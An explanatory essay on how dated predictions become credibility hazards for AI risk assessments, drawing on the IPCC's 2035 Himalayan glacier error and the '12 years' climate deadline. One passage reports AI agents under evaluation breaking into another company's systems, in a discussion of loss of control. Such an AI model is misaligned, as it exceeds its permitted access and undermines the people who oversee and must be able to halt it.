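# Dated and specific predictions as credibility hazards for AI risk assessments

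## What AI risk assessments are and how their predictions can fail

An assessment is a report in which an expert body summarises the evidence on a subject for governments. Its writers mostly judge the quality of existing research and set out what follows from it. Because governments also want to know what is coming, assessments include predictions, and some of those turn out wrong. A prediction is a credibility hazard if its failure could lead readers to distrust the rest of the report. The best-known example is the claim in a 2007 UN climate report that Himalayan glaciers would very likely vanish by 2035. The claim had no basis, and its exposure in 2010 damaged the report's credibility even though the main findings stood. Assessments of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cover a faster-moving subject than climate assessments do, and they are much newer, so their writers have a shorter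 record to learn from.

### Who writes them, and for whom

The glacier sentence appeared in a report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the panel in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. According to the IPCC (2024), hundreds of scientists volunteer as authors, thousands of other experts review the drafts, and the results go to governments at all levels and to the UN climate negotiations. Government representatives then approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most readers see, line by line and by consensus, as Ouranos' *Understanding the IPCC* (2026) explains. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) say the whole process takes five to seven years and credit it with a high level of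 political buy-in. It also allows governments to delay the work. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that in December 2026 member states again put off deciding when the next three reports will appear.

The closest AI counterpart in subject matter is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The second edition came out in February (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and has ultimate responsibility for it. More than 30 people write it for policymakers, but it contains no policy recommendations. Nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations comment on the drafts, but no government approves the text.

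The writers also draw on a wider range of sources than the IPCC traditionally has. Much AI research first appears as grey literature, meaning reports and articles that no journal has peer reviewed, and a report that waited for the journals would be out of date when published. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) notes that the writers instead select sources by their own judgment of originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations. He adds that the report's main purpose is to gather evidence, and that it does not form a scientific consensus. A forecast in the report may therefore be someone else's estimate that the writers chose to include.

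The third body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) in July for the UN's member states. The report presents the "broad consensus" of the members, who need not endorse every point. According to the report's web page, the next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

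Neither AI body has anything like the IPCC's years of review or its approval by governments. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator for a bloc of developing countries, points out that the thematic briefs the UN panel issues between its annual reports get even less scientific scrutiny. Publishing yearly does let the writers correct a bad sentence within months. But the two projects also share people. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advise the International AI Safety Report and sit on the UN panel, so readers who lose faith in one project may well lose faith in the other.

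### The parts of a forward-looking statement

A prediction can include an event, a date, a probability, a condition and a source. This invented example has all five: "A survey of forecasters gives a 70% chance that, if spending on computing keeps growing, an AI system will complete a month-long software project by the end of 2028." The event is the finished project, the condition is growth in spending, and the source is the survey. Few sentences in real assessments have all five parts, and leaving some out changes what kind of claim the sentence makes. The table gives four invented statements on the same subject.

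| Kind of statement | Example | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prediction | An AI system will complete a month-long software project by the end of 2028. | The end of 2028 arrives and no system has done so. |
| Conditional forecast | If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every seven months, a system will complete such a project by the end of 2028. | The doubling continues and no system has done so. If the doubling stops, nobody has tested the forecast. |
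| Scenario | In one possible future AI systems complete such projects by 2028; in another, progress stalls first. | Events fall outside every scenario in the set, or somebody shows that one of the scenarios was never possible. |
| Precautionary statement | Tests could not rule out that current systems can complete such a project. | Tests available at the time had in fact ruled it out. |

Assessing a conditional forecast means judging separately whether the condition will hold and whether the event will follow if it does. For example, the UN panel's preliminary report predicts that if recent improvement continues, AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) will "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. The condition is clear enough, since the panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months. But "soon" sets no deadline, so it would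 be hard to show that the forecast was wrong even if the trend held.

Scenarios are less likely than predictions to be proved wrong, but they are also less informative. In a glossary, the IPCC (2014) cautioned that its baseline scenarios, which assume no new climate policy, "are not intended to be predictions of the future". Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI up to 2030, drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and ranging from stagnation to acceleration. It is hard to imagine an outcome that would fall outside that range. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) recognise the problem in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, where they ask for findings general enough to reflect the evidence "but not so general that they lose substantive meaning".

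Precautionary statements are the easiest to misjudge because they describe the state of the evidence, even when they sound like claims about the world. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That sentence would remain true even if better tests later showed that the models gave no such help, or if any number of years passed without an attack. Evidence that the earlier tests had settled the question, or that the companies never reached this conclusion, would show it to be false. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took similar care in a September 2026 brief on loss of human control over AI. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief neither predicts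 severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

Whether a prediction has failed can depend on how the event is defined. In February, Bengio and colleagues described loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel's September brief on the breach uses a broader definition, under which control is lost once people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. People did stop these agents, so the breach does not contradict the February judgment under its original definition, but it arguably does under the brief's.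 Forecasters avoid such disputes with resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true.

### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC has the most developed vocabulary for stating how sure its authors are. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, and Mastrandrea and colleagues tie each likelihood term to a range of numbers:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
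|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap by design, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

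Confidence describes how well supported a statement is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into one of five confidence levels from "very low" to "very high". For example, the likelihood that a coin lands heads is 50%, and confidence in that figure is very high because the evidence is plentiful and undisputed. An expert who gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance because she has no idea has little basis for the figure, and the guidance rules out using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. It also reserves likelihood terms for findings held with high or very high confidence. Applied strictly to AI, that rule would keep probabilities out of many of the claims for which policymakers most want them.

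These definitions date from 2010. In the 2007 volume that contained the glacier sentence, "high confidence" meant about 8 chances in 10 of being correct, according to the IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment*. Mastrandrea and colleagues ended that practice and told authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later IPCC special reports, cites criticism that authors had applied the revised scheme inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remained unclear. If the IPCC's own authors struggle with the difference, outside readers are unlikely to do better.

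### Unsupported claims, missed forecasts and misread statements

People use the word "wrong" for three different failures. One is making a claim without adequate evidence at the time it is published. The glacier sentence failed in this way, and checking its source was enough to show it. The sentence would have been an error of assessment even if the glaciers had vanished by 2035.

A forecast misses when it had reasonable evidence behind it but events went the other way. Writers can miss by giving a 10% chance to an event that happens or a 90% chance to one that doesn't. A single miss is weak evidence that the probability was wrong. Someone who forecasts a 90% chance of a dry day may have had the odds exactly right even if it rains.

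A misread statement is a sound one that readers took for something stronger. "Could not rule out" becomes "can" in a headline, or a scenario becomes a prediction. Readers can also misread likelihood terms. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a commentary on an IPCC summary that printed no numbers beside its uncertainty terms, cites research in which readers gave such words a wide range of numerical values. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that readers may interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how grave the consequences seem. AI assessments deal with some very grave consequences, so their writers should expect this kind of misreading often.

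Better source-checking prevents unsupported claims and clearer wording reduces misreading, but even careful forecasters will miss some predictions. Forecasters are well calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about one in ten of the predictions they make with 90% confidence should fail. If none ever did, their stated probabilities would be wrong.

Suppose a report makes 20 statements about the future, each correctly held at 90%, and suppose they are independent, so that the failure of one makes no other more or less likely to fail. The expected number of misses is 20 × 0.1 = 2. The chance of no miss at all is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times:

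0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or about 12%.

So even perfectly calibrated forecasters would have at least one miss in about 88% of such reports. They would have five or more only about 4% of the time, so a reader who saw that many could fairly suspect that 90% had been too high. A large enough set of statements can also reveal excess caution. If 100 statements given 90% probability all came true, that probability was almost certainly too low, because this would happen only about 3 times in 100,000 if 90% were right.

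This calculation is weak because it treats the statements as independent. Forecasts about AI weapons, jobs and autonomous agents all depend on the same assumption about how fast AI systems improve. In the extreme case, either all 20 statements are right or all 20 are wrong. The expected number of misses is still two, but the report now has a 90% chance of no misses and a 10% chance of 20. Real reports presumably fall somewhere between independence and this extreme, with misses that come in clusters and look much worse to an outsider than the stated probabilities would suggest.

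Some misses are normal, and how they affect the report's standing depends partly on who is reading. Some critics opposed an "IPCC for AI" before it had published anything. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, published *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* in response to the Bletchley summit. The paper argues that the IPCC overstates risks, plays down uncertainty and favours scientists who conform, and that an AI panel would repeat these faults. Pouget and colleagues mention the opposite accusation, that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. As early as the interim edition of May 2024, Ireland's representative on the AI report's own advisory panel put on record a concern that the report's general tone was "excessively negative".

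## The claim that Himalayan glaciers would vanish by 2035

The claim appeared in the Asia chapter of the second volume of the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007). Working Group II, which assesses the impacts of climate change, wrote this volume. A separate team, Working Group I, covers the physical science, including the behaviour of glaciers. Section 10.6.2 of the Asia chapter, which is about half a page long, states that Himalayan glaciers are receding faster than glaciers anywhere else. It adds that if they keep retreating at that pace and the Earth keeps warming at its current rate, the likelihood that they will disappear "by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high". The next sentence predicts that their total area will likely shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, and cites a 2005 report from the conservation organisation WWF.

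The IPCC called the likelihood that the glaciers would vanish by 2035 "very high", a term that is not on its official scale. Banerjee and Collins (2010) point out in *Drilling Down*, the most detailed reconstruction of the error, that the official term was "very likely". They also note that the *New York Times* misquoted the sentence as "very likely" and that the *Sunday Times* told readers the IPCC meant more than 90%. They are right about the terminology, but few readers would take a "very high" likelihood to mean much less than 90%.

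The two conditions made the sentence a conditional forecast, but the forecast was wrong even if both conditions held. The glaciers would have lasted for centuries if they had kept shrinking at the same rate as they were then.

### Why the date was impossible

In *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) calculated that for the claim to be true, the glaciers would have had to lose ice 25 times as fast between 1999 and 2035 as they had between 1960 and 1999.

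A rougher calculation gives a smaller multiple but the same verdict. To estimate how much water the glaciers hold, Kargel, Armstrong and colleagues (2009), in *Complex and shifting Himalayan glacier changes point to complex and shifting climate*, assumed that the ice averages 125 metres thick, and they considered a thinning rate of half a metre a year. At that rate the average glacier would last

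125 ÷ 0.5 = 250 years.

Ice 125 metres thick would have to thin by about 3.6 metres a year to disappear between 2000 and 2035, which is seven times the assumed rate. The multiple depends heavily on how thick the ice is taken to be, but at the assumed rate no reasonable thickness would let it disappear by 2035.

Some glaciers would also take much longer to melt than the average. The Khumbu Glacier, below Mount Everest, is about 175 metres thick on average and was thinning by about 0.4 metres a year. Kargel and colleagues estimated that most of its ice would take 175 years to melt even if the thinning sped up to a metre a year. In their fastest case, large meltwater lakes form and eat away the glacier's lower tongue, but a much smaller Khumbu still exists in 2060. Ice near the summits is so cold that moderate warming would not remove it at all. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist at the University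 of Innsbruck, said in MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) that the Himalaya would have to warm by 18 °C, and stay that warm, for the highest glaciers to melt. Most scenarios had only a few degrees of warming over the following century.

Readers could see that something was wrong with the area figures without knowing any glaciology. Himalayan glaciers cover about 33,000 square kilometres, so they would have to triple in size to reach the predicted 100,000. The preceding paragraph on the IPCC's archived page gives their area as three million hectares, or 30,000 square kilometres. The glaciers also could not both disappear by 2035 and keep a fifth of their area in that year.

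### Where the date came from

The usual explanation is that somebody turned 2350 into 2035. It accounts for only part of the passage.

In 1996 the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov published a forecast that the total area of the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would fall from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. On 30 April 1999 the Indian environmental magazine *Down To Earth* ran an article about the Himalaya by Mridula Chettri, which quoted this forecast but changed the year to 2035 and the subject to "the glacier". The IPCC's sentence about area repeats both mistakes.

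Chettri's article also contains the material for the IPCC's sentence about the glaciers disappearing. She quoted a study by the International Commission for Snow and Ice as finding a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035. She then quoted Syed Hasnain of Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, who said this might happen much sooner if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Joined together, the two quotations match the IPCC's sentence almost word for word, which explains why that sentence has two conditions that mean nearly the same thing.

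Hasnain chaired the commission's working group on the Himalaya, and the study was his own report, which the commission never published. Cogley and colleagues say it includes no date for when the glaciers would disappear. Banerjee and Collins found nothing in it resembling Chettri's quotation. They suspect she attributed to the report something she thought Hasnain had told her in an interview.

Other journalists attributed the date to Hasnain that summer. In *Himalayan glaciers are melting fast*, a June story for the *Independent*, Arthur (1999) reported Hasnain's warning that glaciers could disappear from the central and eastern Himalayas by 2035. A July newspaper story, preserved in a mailing-list post by Owens, widened this to "the glaciers in the region". Both stories refer to *New Scientist*, where Fred Pearce had written about Hasnain's work in June. Pearce later said that he had also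 read Chettri's article, so these reports are not independent of one another. Hasnain has since disowned the date, and it is still unclear whether he gave it, misremembered Kotlyakov's, or never said it.

In a WWF report published six years later, *An Overview of Glaciers, Glacier Retreat, and Subsequent Impacts*, Thomas and Chamling Rai (2005) quoted the 2035 statement and credited it to the commission's 1999 report, misprinting "likelihood" as "livelihood". They also quoted the line in *New Scientist* that glaciers in the region would vanish "within 40 years". They tested neither forecast, but their foreword gives the correct glacier area of 33,000 square kilometres.

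| Source | Glaciers covered | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlyakov, 1996 | All those outside the polar regions | Area falls by 80% | 2350 |
| Chettri in *Down To Earth*, April 1999 | Himalayan | Very high likelihood of disappearing; area falls by 80% | 2035 |
| Arthur, June 1999 | Central and eastern Himalayan | Could disappear | 2035 |
| Thomas and Chamling Rai, 2005 | Himalayan | Very high likelihood of disappearing | 2035 |
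| IPCC, 2007 | Himalayan | Very high likelihood of disappearing; area will likely fall by 80% | 2035, "perhaps sooner" |

Accounts disagree about which of these sources the IPCC's authors used. The chapter cites WWF, and Cogley and colleagues trace the sentence about disappearance to the WWF report. Banerjee and Collins argue that the authors copied *Down To Earth* directly, and the texts support them. Chettri's article has wording that corresponds to "and perhaps sooner", but the passage in the WWF report does not. The WWF report also lacks the figure of 500,000 square kilometres. The glacier table in the IPCC's chapter matches Chettri's in order, dates and figures, apart from one added row, and it originally contained the same arithmetic error. The Pindari Glacier retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or 23.5 metres a year, and the WWF report gives this rate correctly. Both tables gave about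 135 metres a year, the result of dividing by 21 instead of 121.

Other parts of section 10.6.2, besides the 2035 passage, also seem to come from Down To Earth. The section repeats the phrase "innumerable rivers that flow across the Indo-Gangetic plains" unchanged from the issue's cover text, *Glaciers beating retreat*. It also repeats a sentence from the magazine's *Melting into thin air* about the retreat of the Gangotri Glacier between 1842 and 1935. Neither magazine text mentions 2035, and the cover text says only that the glaciers can be expected to disappear "one day".

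### What reviewers said, and why the sentence survived

The IPCC published its reviewers' comments and its authors' replies, and Banerjee and Collins went through them. No comment on the first draft identified the errors. One reviewer asked for the glacier table to be removed but did not say why, and the IPCC authors rejected the request as an "irrelevant editorial comment".

The second draft drew sixteen comments on the section, twelve from experts and four from governments. The authors answered eight by saying they had revised the text. In five of those cases the final text was unchanged, and in a sixth they had dealt with one problem and left another.

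David Saltz, an expert reviewer, wrote beside the area figure: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors replied that they had missed the need to clarify this, but they kept both the area figure and the statement that the glaciers would disappear. The government of Japan twice questioned the probabilities. In response, the authors put "likely" in front of "shrink", which attached an official likelihood term to an impossible area figure. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University pointed out that some glaciers in the western Himalaya might be growing, and suggested three papers. The authors said they could not get hold of them, although other parts of the same assessment cite at least one.

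Another reviewer complained that the section had only one reference, and the authors added more, including the WWF report. Banerjee and Collins suggest that an author looking for a source for a passage that had lost its own may have settled on a report about the same subject, though they call this speculation. The citation first appeared in the final draft, so the reviewers never had the chance to check it.

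The review comments show that reviewers challenged the 2035 claim, although MIT Technology Review reported that it "went unchallenged". No published comment said outright that the date was physically impossible. Kaser, a lead author for Working Group I, says he warned the IPCC about the passage in 2006, before publication. Most of the people who understood glaciers best were in his working group, and its own chapter on ice was sound. He told the magazine that any one of the group's glaciologists would have caught the mistake by reading the passage carefully during the normal review.

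The IPCC allows authors to use grey literature if they first assess its quality, which they did not do here. Governments approve only the Summary for Policymakers line by line, so that step could not have caught the 2035 claim, which appeared in neither that summary nor the synthesis report. The summary did say that melting Himalayan glaciers would increase flooding and affect water supplies within two to three decades, and that river flows would later fall as the ice shrank, but it set no date for the glaciers' disappearance. The 2035 claim was minor, so it received less scrutiny and the IPCC could withdraw it without changing any main conclusion.

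### How the error came out

In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a discussion paper on the country's glaciers, Raina's *Himalayan Glaciers* (2009). Jairam Ramesh, the minister, had asked for it, and in his foreword he invited readers to challenge it. The headline in *Science* was that there was no sign yet of a Himalayan meltdown. Rajendra Pachauri, who then chaired the IPCC, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science" and objected that nobody had peer reviewed it. Nobody had peer reviewed the sources for the IPCC's 2035 date either, and he had recently repeated that date in public.

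Raina's paper also made a serious error in suggesting that the glaciers were responding to the climate of up to 15,000 years ago. Graham Cogley, a geographer at Trent University in Canada, and his colleagues considered this no less mistaken than the 2035 claim. But the dispute led Cogley to look up the IPCC's sources. In December, Kargel and colleagues prepared slides because they feared that a NASA press conference was about to repeat errors in both directions. Pearce went back over his old article in January. The letter by Cogley and colleagues appeared online on 20 January 2010. The same day, the IPCC issued a statement in which it regretted the "poorly substantiated estimates" and admitted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

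The sentence had been in print for nearly three years, and many people had repeated it in good faith. *MIT Technology Review* had also repeated it and had to correct a recent feature. The people who exposed the error were mostly glaciologists who accepted the rest of the IPCC's findings, and one of them, Kaser, was an IPCC author. Cogley said he was still convinced that the great bulk of the assessment was trustworthy.

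Press coverage focused on the number of mistakes in so short a passage. Associated Press' *UN climate report riddled with errors on glaciers* (2010) counted five, including the date, the area, the Pindari arithmetic and the attribution to WWF. It did not list another doubtful IPCC forecast a few lines further down, that the Ganges, the Indus and the Brahmaputra could likely become seasonal rivers "in the near future". Kargel and colleagues estimated that the long-term loss of glacier ice contributed only about 1.2% of those rivers' combined flow, and expected the flow to fall by several per cent within 50 to 100 years. The river forecast arguably mattered more to people in the region than the one about the ice. Without a date it was much harder to quote and refute, which may be why it attracted so little attention.

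Patrick Michaels of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called on Pachauri to resign. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the University of Colorado, told the Associated Press that the errors pointed to a "systematic breakdown in IPCC procedures" and that there could be more mistakes. Pielke's criticism was the more serious one because readers cannot check a report this long themselves and have to rely on the process behind it. In this case, the process had failed even though reviewers had raised objections.

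In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, which the world's science academies had set up to advise governments, to review how the IPCC worked. *Climate change assessments* (InterAcademy Council, 2010) found that the IPCC's authors had not adequately considered some of the reviewers' comments on the glacier passage. The review committee wanted the IPCC's review editors, whose job is to see that authors answer reviewers, to make full use of their authority. It also objected to vague statements elsewhere in the Working Group II volume. In the preface, the committee's chair, Harold Shapiro, noted that a Dutch government agency had concluded that the assessment's key findings were unaffected. In 2011 the IPCC adopted a formal procedure for handling alleged errors. The IPCC's archived page still prints the 2035 sentence, preceded by the word "Errata".

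### How much harm the error did

Kargel and several colleagues later argued that the error had contributed to a political retreat from action on climate change. This is plausible, but the error came to light at the end of a bad winter for climate policy, and several other things could explain a retreat.

In November 2009, hackers released e-mails between climate scientists at the University of East Anglia and colleagues elsewhere. Opponents of climate policy claimed the messages showed scientists manipulating data and shutting out critics, and the affair became known as Climategate. In December, the UN climate summit in Copenhagen ended without a binding agreement. On 19 January 2010, the day before the IPCC's statement, the Democrats lost the Senate seat that gave them the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and with it much of their hope of passing a US climate law. In the introduction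 to *Drilling Down*, the editor lists most of these troubles and expects them to have a "cumulative impact" on public opinion.

Opinion surveys help separate them because their interview dates are known. The table compares results from the Pew Research Center, a joint project of Yale and George Mason universities, and the British polling company Populus.

| Survey | Share of adults who | Earlier result | Later result | What happened in between |
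|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, United States | Saw solid evidence that the Earth is warming | 71% (April 2008) | 57% (October 2009) | None of these events |
| Pew, United States | Saw solid evidence that the Earth is warming | 57% (October 2009) | 59% (October 2010) | Climategate, Copenhagen, the glacier error |
| Yale and George Mason, United States | Trusted scientists for information on global warming | Just over 80% (autumn 2008) | 74% (around New Year 2010) | Climategate, Copenhagen |
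| Populus, Britain | Thought climate change was happening | 83% (November 2009) | 75% (February 2010) | Climategate, Copenhagen, the glacier error |

The large fall in Pew's figures came before any of these events, so the glacier error cannot have caused it. The figure hardly moved over the next year, when all three events took place. The Yale and George Mason survey measures trust better, and trust did fall, but the interviews ended a couple of weeks before the error made international headlines. Only the British results could reflect an effect of the error, and even there an eight-point drop in three months has several possible causes, including an unusually cold winter.

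In June 2010 Jon Krosnick, a political scientist at Stanford University, reported survey results showing that 13% of Americans knew about the errors in the IPCC's reports and thought they showed that climate scientists should not be trusted. The figure for the East Anglia e-mails was 9%. He found no decline in overall trust in environmental scientists compared with earlier years. The 13% is probably the best available upper estimate of how many Americans came to distrust climate scientists because of the glacier error. It is likely too high, since critics were also attacking other passages in the IPCC's reports, and some of the 13% presumably distrusted climate scientists already.

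None of these surveys asked about politicians, among whom Kargel and his colleagues saw the damage. The order of events also limits how much the error can explain about politicians' actions. The Copenhagen summit had ended a month before the IPCC's statement. In December 2010, after nearly a year of bad publicity for the panel, governments meeting in Cancún formally adopted the goal of keeping warming below 2 °C. The error may still have had a small effect by giving opponents an example that was short, easy to understand and impossible to defend, but the available evidence can neither confirm this nor rule it out.

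The harm to the IPCC is much better documented. Chris Field, who had led Working Group II since 2008, called the episode "an unfortunate black mark" on a body with a reputation as the gold standard in assessment. The panel had to apologise, submit to an outside review that cost the UN Environment Programme $950,000 under its contract alone, and change its procedures. Pachauri spent months under pressure to resign. A newer assessment body, with fewer allies and no Nobel Peace Prize, might find it harder to recover from similar damage. The episode therefore supports a fairly modest warning that one bad sentence can lose an institution a good deal of time and standing, but it does not show that such a sentence can turn the public against a whole field of science.

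### A claim that never reached its date

Glaciologists discredited the 2035 claim 25 years before the predicted date by reading its sources and doing some arithmetic. This limits what writers of AI assessments can learn from the case, because many of their claims are about the next one to five years, and most people will judge those claims by what happens.

Some of the IPCC's remedies also apply to AI risk assessments. These rely heavily on grey literature, so they could easily repeat a claim that, like the 2035 date, passed from an interview to a magazine to an advocacy report. Reading every cited source and giving reviewers access to it would prevent most errors of this kind, but even careful forecasters will still get some predictions wrong.

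Specialists took nearly three years to expose the glacier claim, but anyone who remembers the date can notice that a forecast for 2028 has missed, and political opponents have every reason to remember it. Yet a missed forecast should damage credibility less than the glacier error did, because a sound forecast can miss without anyone having done anything wrong. The glacier error showed that authors had ignored their reviewers, which is a good reason to worry about the rest of the report. Experiments on trust could test whether readers make that distinction.

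An AI risk assessment may also be harder to correct. The IPCC could disown one paragraph and keep the rest of its assessment because no other finding depended on the 2035 date. The forecasts in an AI assessment share an assumption about the pace of progress, so if that assumption is wrong, the writers would have to revise much of the report and could not truthfully call the mistake isolated.

The direction of an error also affects the criticism it attracts. The IPCC's date was centuries too early, so critics could present it as alarmism. A predicted date that proved too late would invite the opposite charge, that the assessors had been complacent. Banerjee and Collins made a similar point about climate science in 2010, noting that the IPCC's long-term temperature projections might prove too low.

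The glaciers still exist but are shrinking faster than before. *In full retreat* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reports a UNESCO finding that glaciers in the Hindu Kush Himalaya, the wider region that includes the Himalaya, retreated 65% faster between 2011 and 2020 than in the previous decade. With 2 °C of global warming, half of them could vanish. The International Centre for Integrated Mountain Development, an intergovernmental body based in Kathmandu, projected in 2023 that the region's glaciers could lose up to 80% of their volume by 2100 if emissions stay high. Both projections depend on how much the world warms, and some ice is projected to remain in 2100 even with high emissions.

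## The 1.5 °C deadline and the record of climate model projections

The glacier date was wrong when the IPCC published it. In 2018 the panel published a much more careful date range, and within months politicians were telling voters that the world had 12 years left. This time the mistake was in the retelling, but critics could still hold it against climate science. Temperature projections are a better test of the science itself. Modellers have published them since 1970, so there are decades of measurements to compare them with.

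### What the panel wrote in 2018

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments adopted 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures as a more ambitious limit on warming and invited the IPCC to report on it. The resulting summary in *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018) mentions 2030 in two quite different statements.

The IPCC's 2018 report *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* stated that warming, which had already reached about 1 °C because of human activity, was "likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052" if it continued at the current rate. "Likely" allowed up to a one-in-three chance that the date would fall outside that range. The report also described what it would take to meet the 1.5 °C target. In modelled pathways that never exceed 1.5 °C by more than 0.1 °C, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

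Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and a lead author of the report, explained where the dates came from in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric* (2019). Warming had just passed 1 °C and was increasing by slightly more than 0.2 °C a decade, so the remaining half a degree would take until about 2040. But warming might already have reached 1.2 °C and be increasing by 0.25 °C a decade. In that case the time left was

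(1.5 − 1.2) ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 decades, or 12 years,

which gives 2030. Twelve years was therefore the early end of the range, and the late end was 34 years away.

### How the range became "12 years"

Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) write in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* that scientists themselves took the first steps towards a deadline. Over two decades, scientists and negotiators turned the vague aim of avoiding "dangerous" climate change into a temperature limit. Modellers converted the limit into a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before crossing it. Dividing the budget by annual emissions then gives the time remaining.

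The estimated time left depends heavily on which carbon budget is used. Allen and colleagues put emissions at about 42 billion tonnes a year. For a 66% chance of staying below 1.5 °C, using one measure of global temperature, they estimated a remaining budget of 420 billion tonnes, which would last 10 years. For a 50% chance, using another measure, they estimated 770 billion tonnes, or about 18 years. Concordia University in Canada and a research institute in Germany nevertheless ran clocks on their websites that counted down by the second.

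Some reporters, such as Chestney and Chung (2018) at Reuters, gave both the forecast's range and its condition that warming continue at its current pace. Dengler's *Dire New UN Climate Change Report Says Earth Has 12 Years to Take Action*, in Discover magazine, put the deadline in the headline and gave the range only in the text. The IPCC had also drawn attention to the year. On publication day it tweeted a co-chair's remark that "What happens between now and 2030 is critical" (reproduced in Transcend Media Service's *Global Warming Report, an ‘Ear-Splitting Wake-Up Call’ Warns UN Chief*).

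In January 2019 the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez left out both the temperature and the range. She said young Americans were thinking that "The world is gonna end in 12 years if we don't address climate change", according to The Hill's *Ocasio-Cortez*. The next day she tweeted that the UN gave us 12 years "to fix it". The Stream's *Ocasio-Cortez’s Climate Alarm Isn’t Shocking. She’s Just Repeating Months of Media Narrative* points out that her evidence was two news articles, from Vox and the Guardian. She later complained that Republicans had taken "dry humor + sarcasm" literally, but Hot Air (2021), a conservative blog, was still mocking the line two years later.

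Beto O'Rourke, who was seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, was more sober that March when he told Iowans that scientists were "absolutely unanimous" that no more than 12 years remained to take "incredibly bold action". James Skea, a co-chair of the 2018 report, replied in the Associated Press's *AP FACT CHECK* that the panel "did not say we have 12 years left to save the world" and that there was "no cliff edge".

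The UN also ran its own countdown. Later that month, its page for the United Nations' *High-Level Meeting on Climate and Sustainable Development for All* announced "Only 11 years left to prevent irreversible damage from climate change". UN Climate Change's *General Assembly High-Level Meeting Urges Climate Ambition* (2019) reports that the president of the General Assembly told delegates that 11 years remained to avert catastrophe. In July 2022, a UN news story carried by Global Issues, *‘Moment for Nature’ essential to beat back threats, spur climate action* (2022), put the remaining time at "less than eight years". Because the IPCC is a UN body, it could hardly expect the public to see these claims as separate from its own.

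### Whether a deadline helps or harms

Asayama and colleagues argue that a deadline encourages panic beforehand and disbelief afterwards. People who believe that time is about to run out may declare an emergency, which politicians could use to justify authoritarian rule or solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). Most damage from climate change is gradual or intermittent, so conditions will probably change little from the day before a deadline to the day after. If no disaster arrives on the date, the public may conclude that scientists raised a false alarm.

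They also expect policymakers to move the deadline instead of meeting it. Governments could let temperatures pass 1.5 °C temporarily and count only the eventual return. Solar geoengineering could hold temperatures down while emissions continued, but someone would later have to remove the accumulated carbon dioxide. The essay bases this concern on psychological research in which people who were short of time borrowed too much of it. The essay includes no test of how people responded to the 12-year message, so it is better evidence that the danger is plausible than that it is large.

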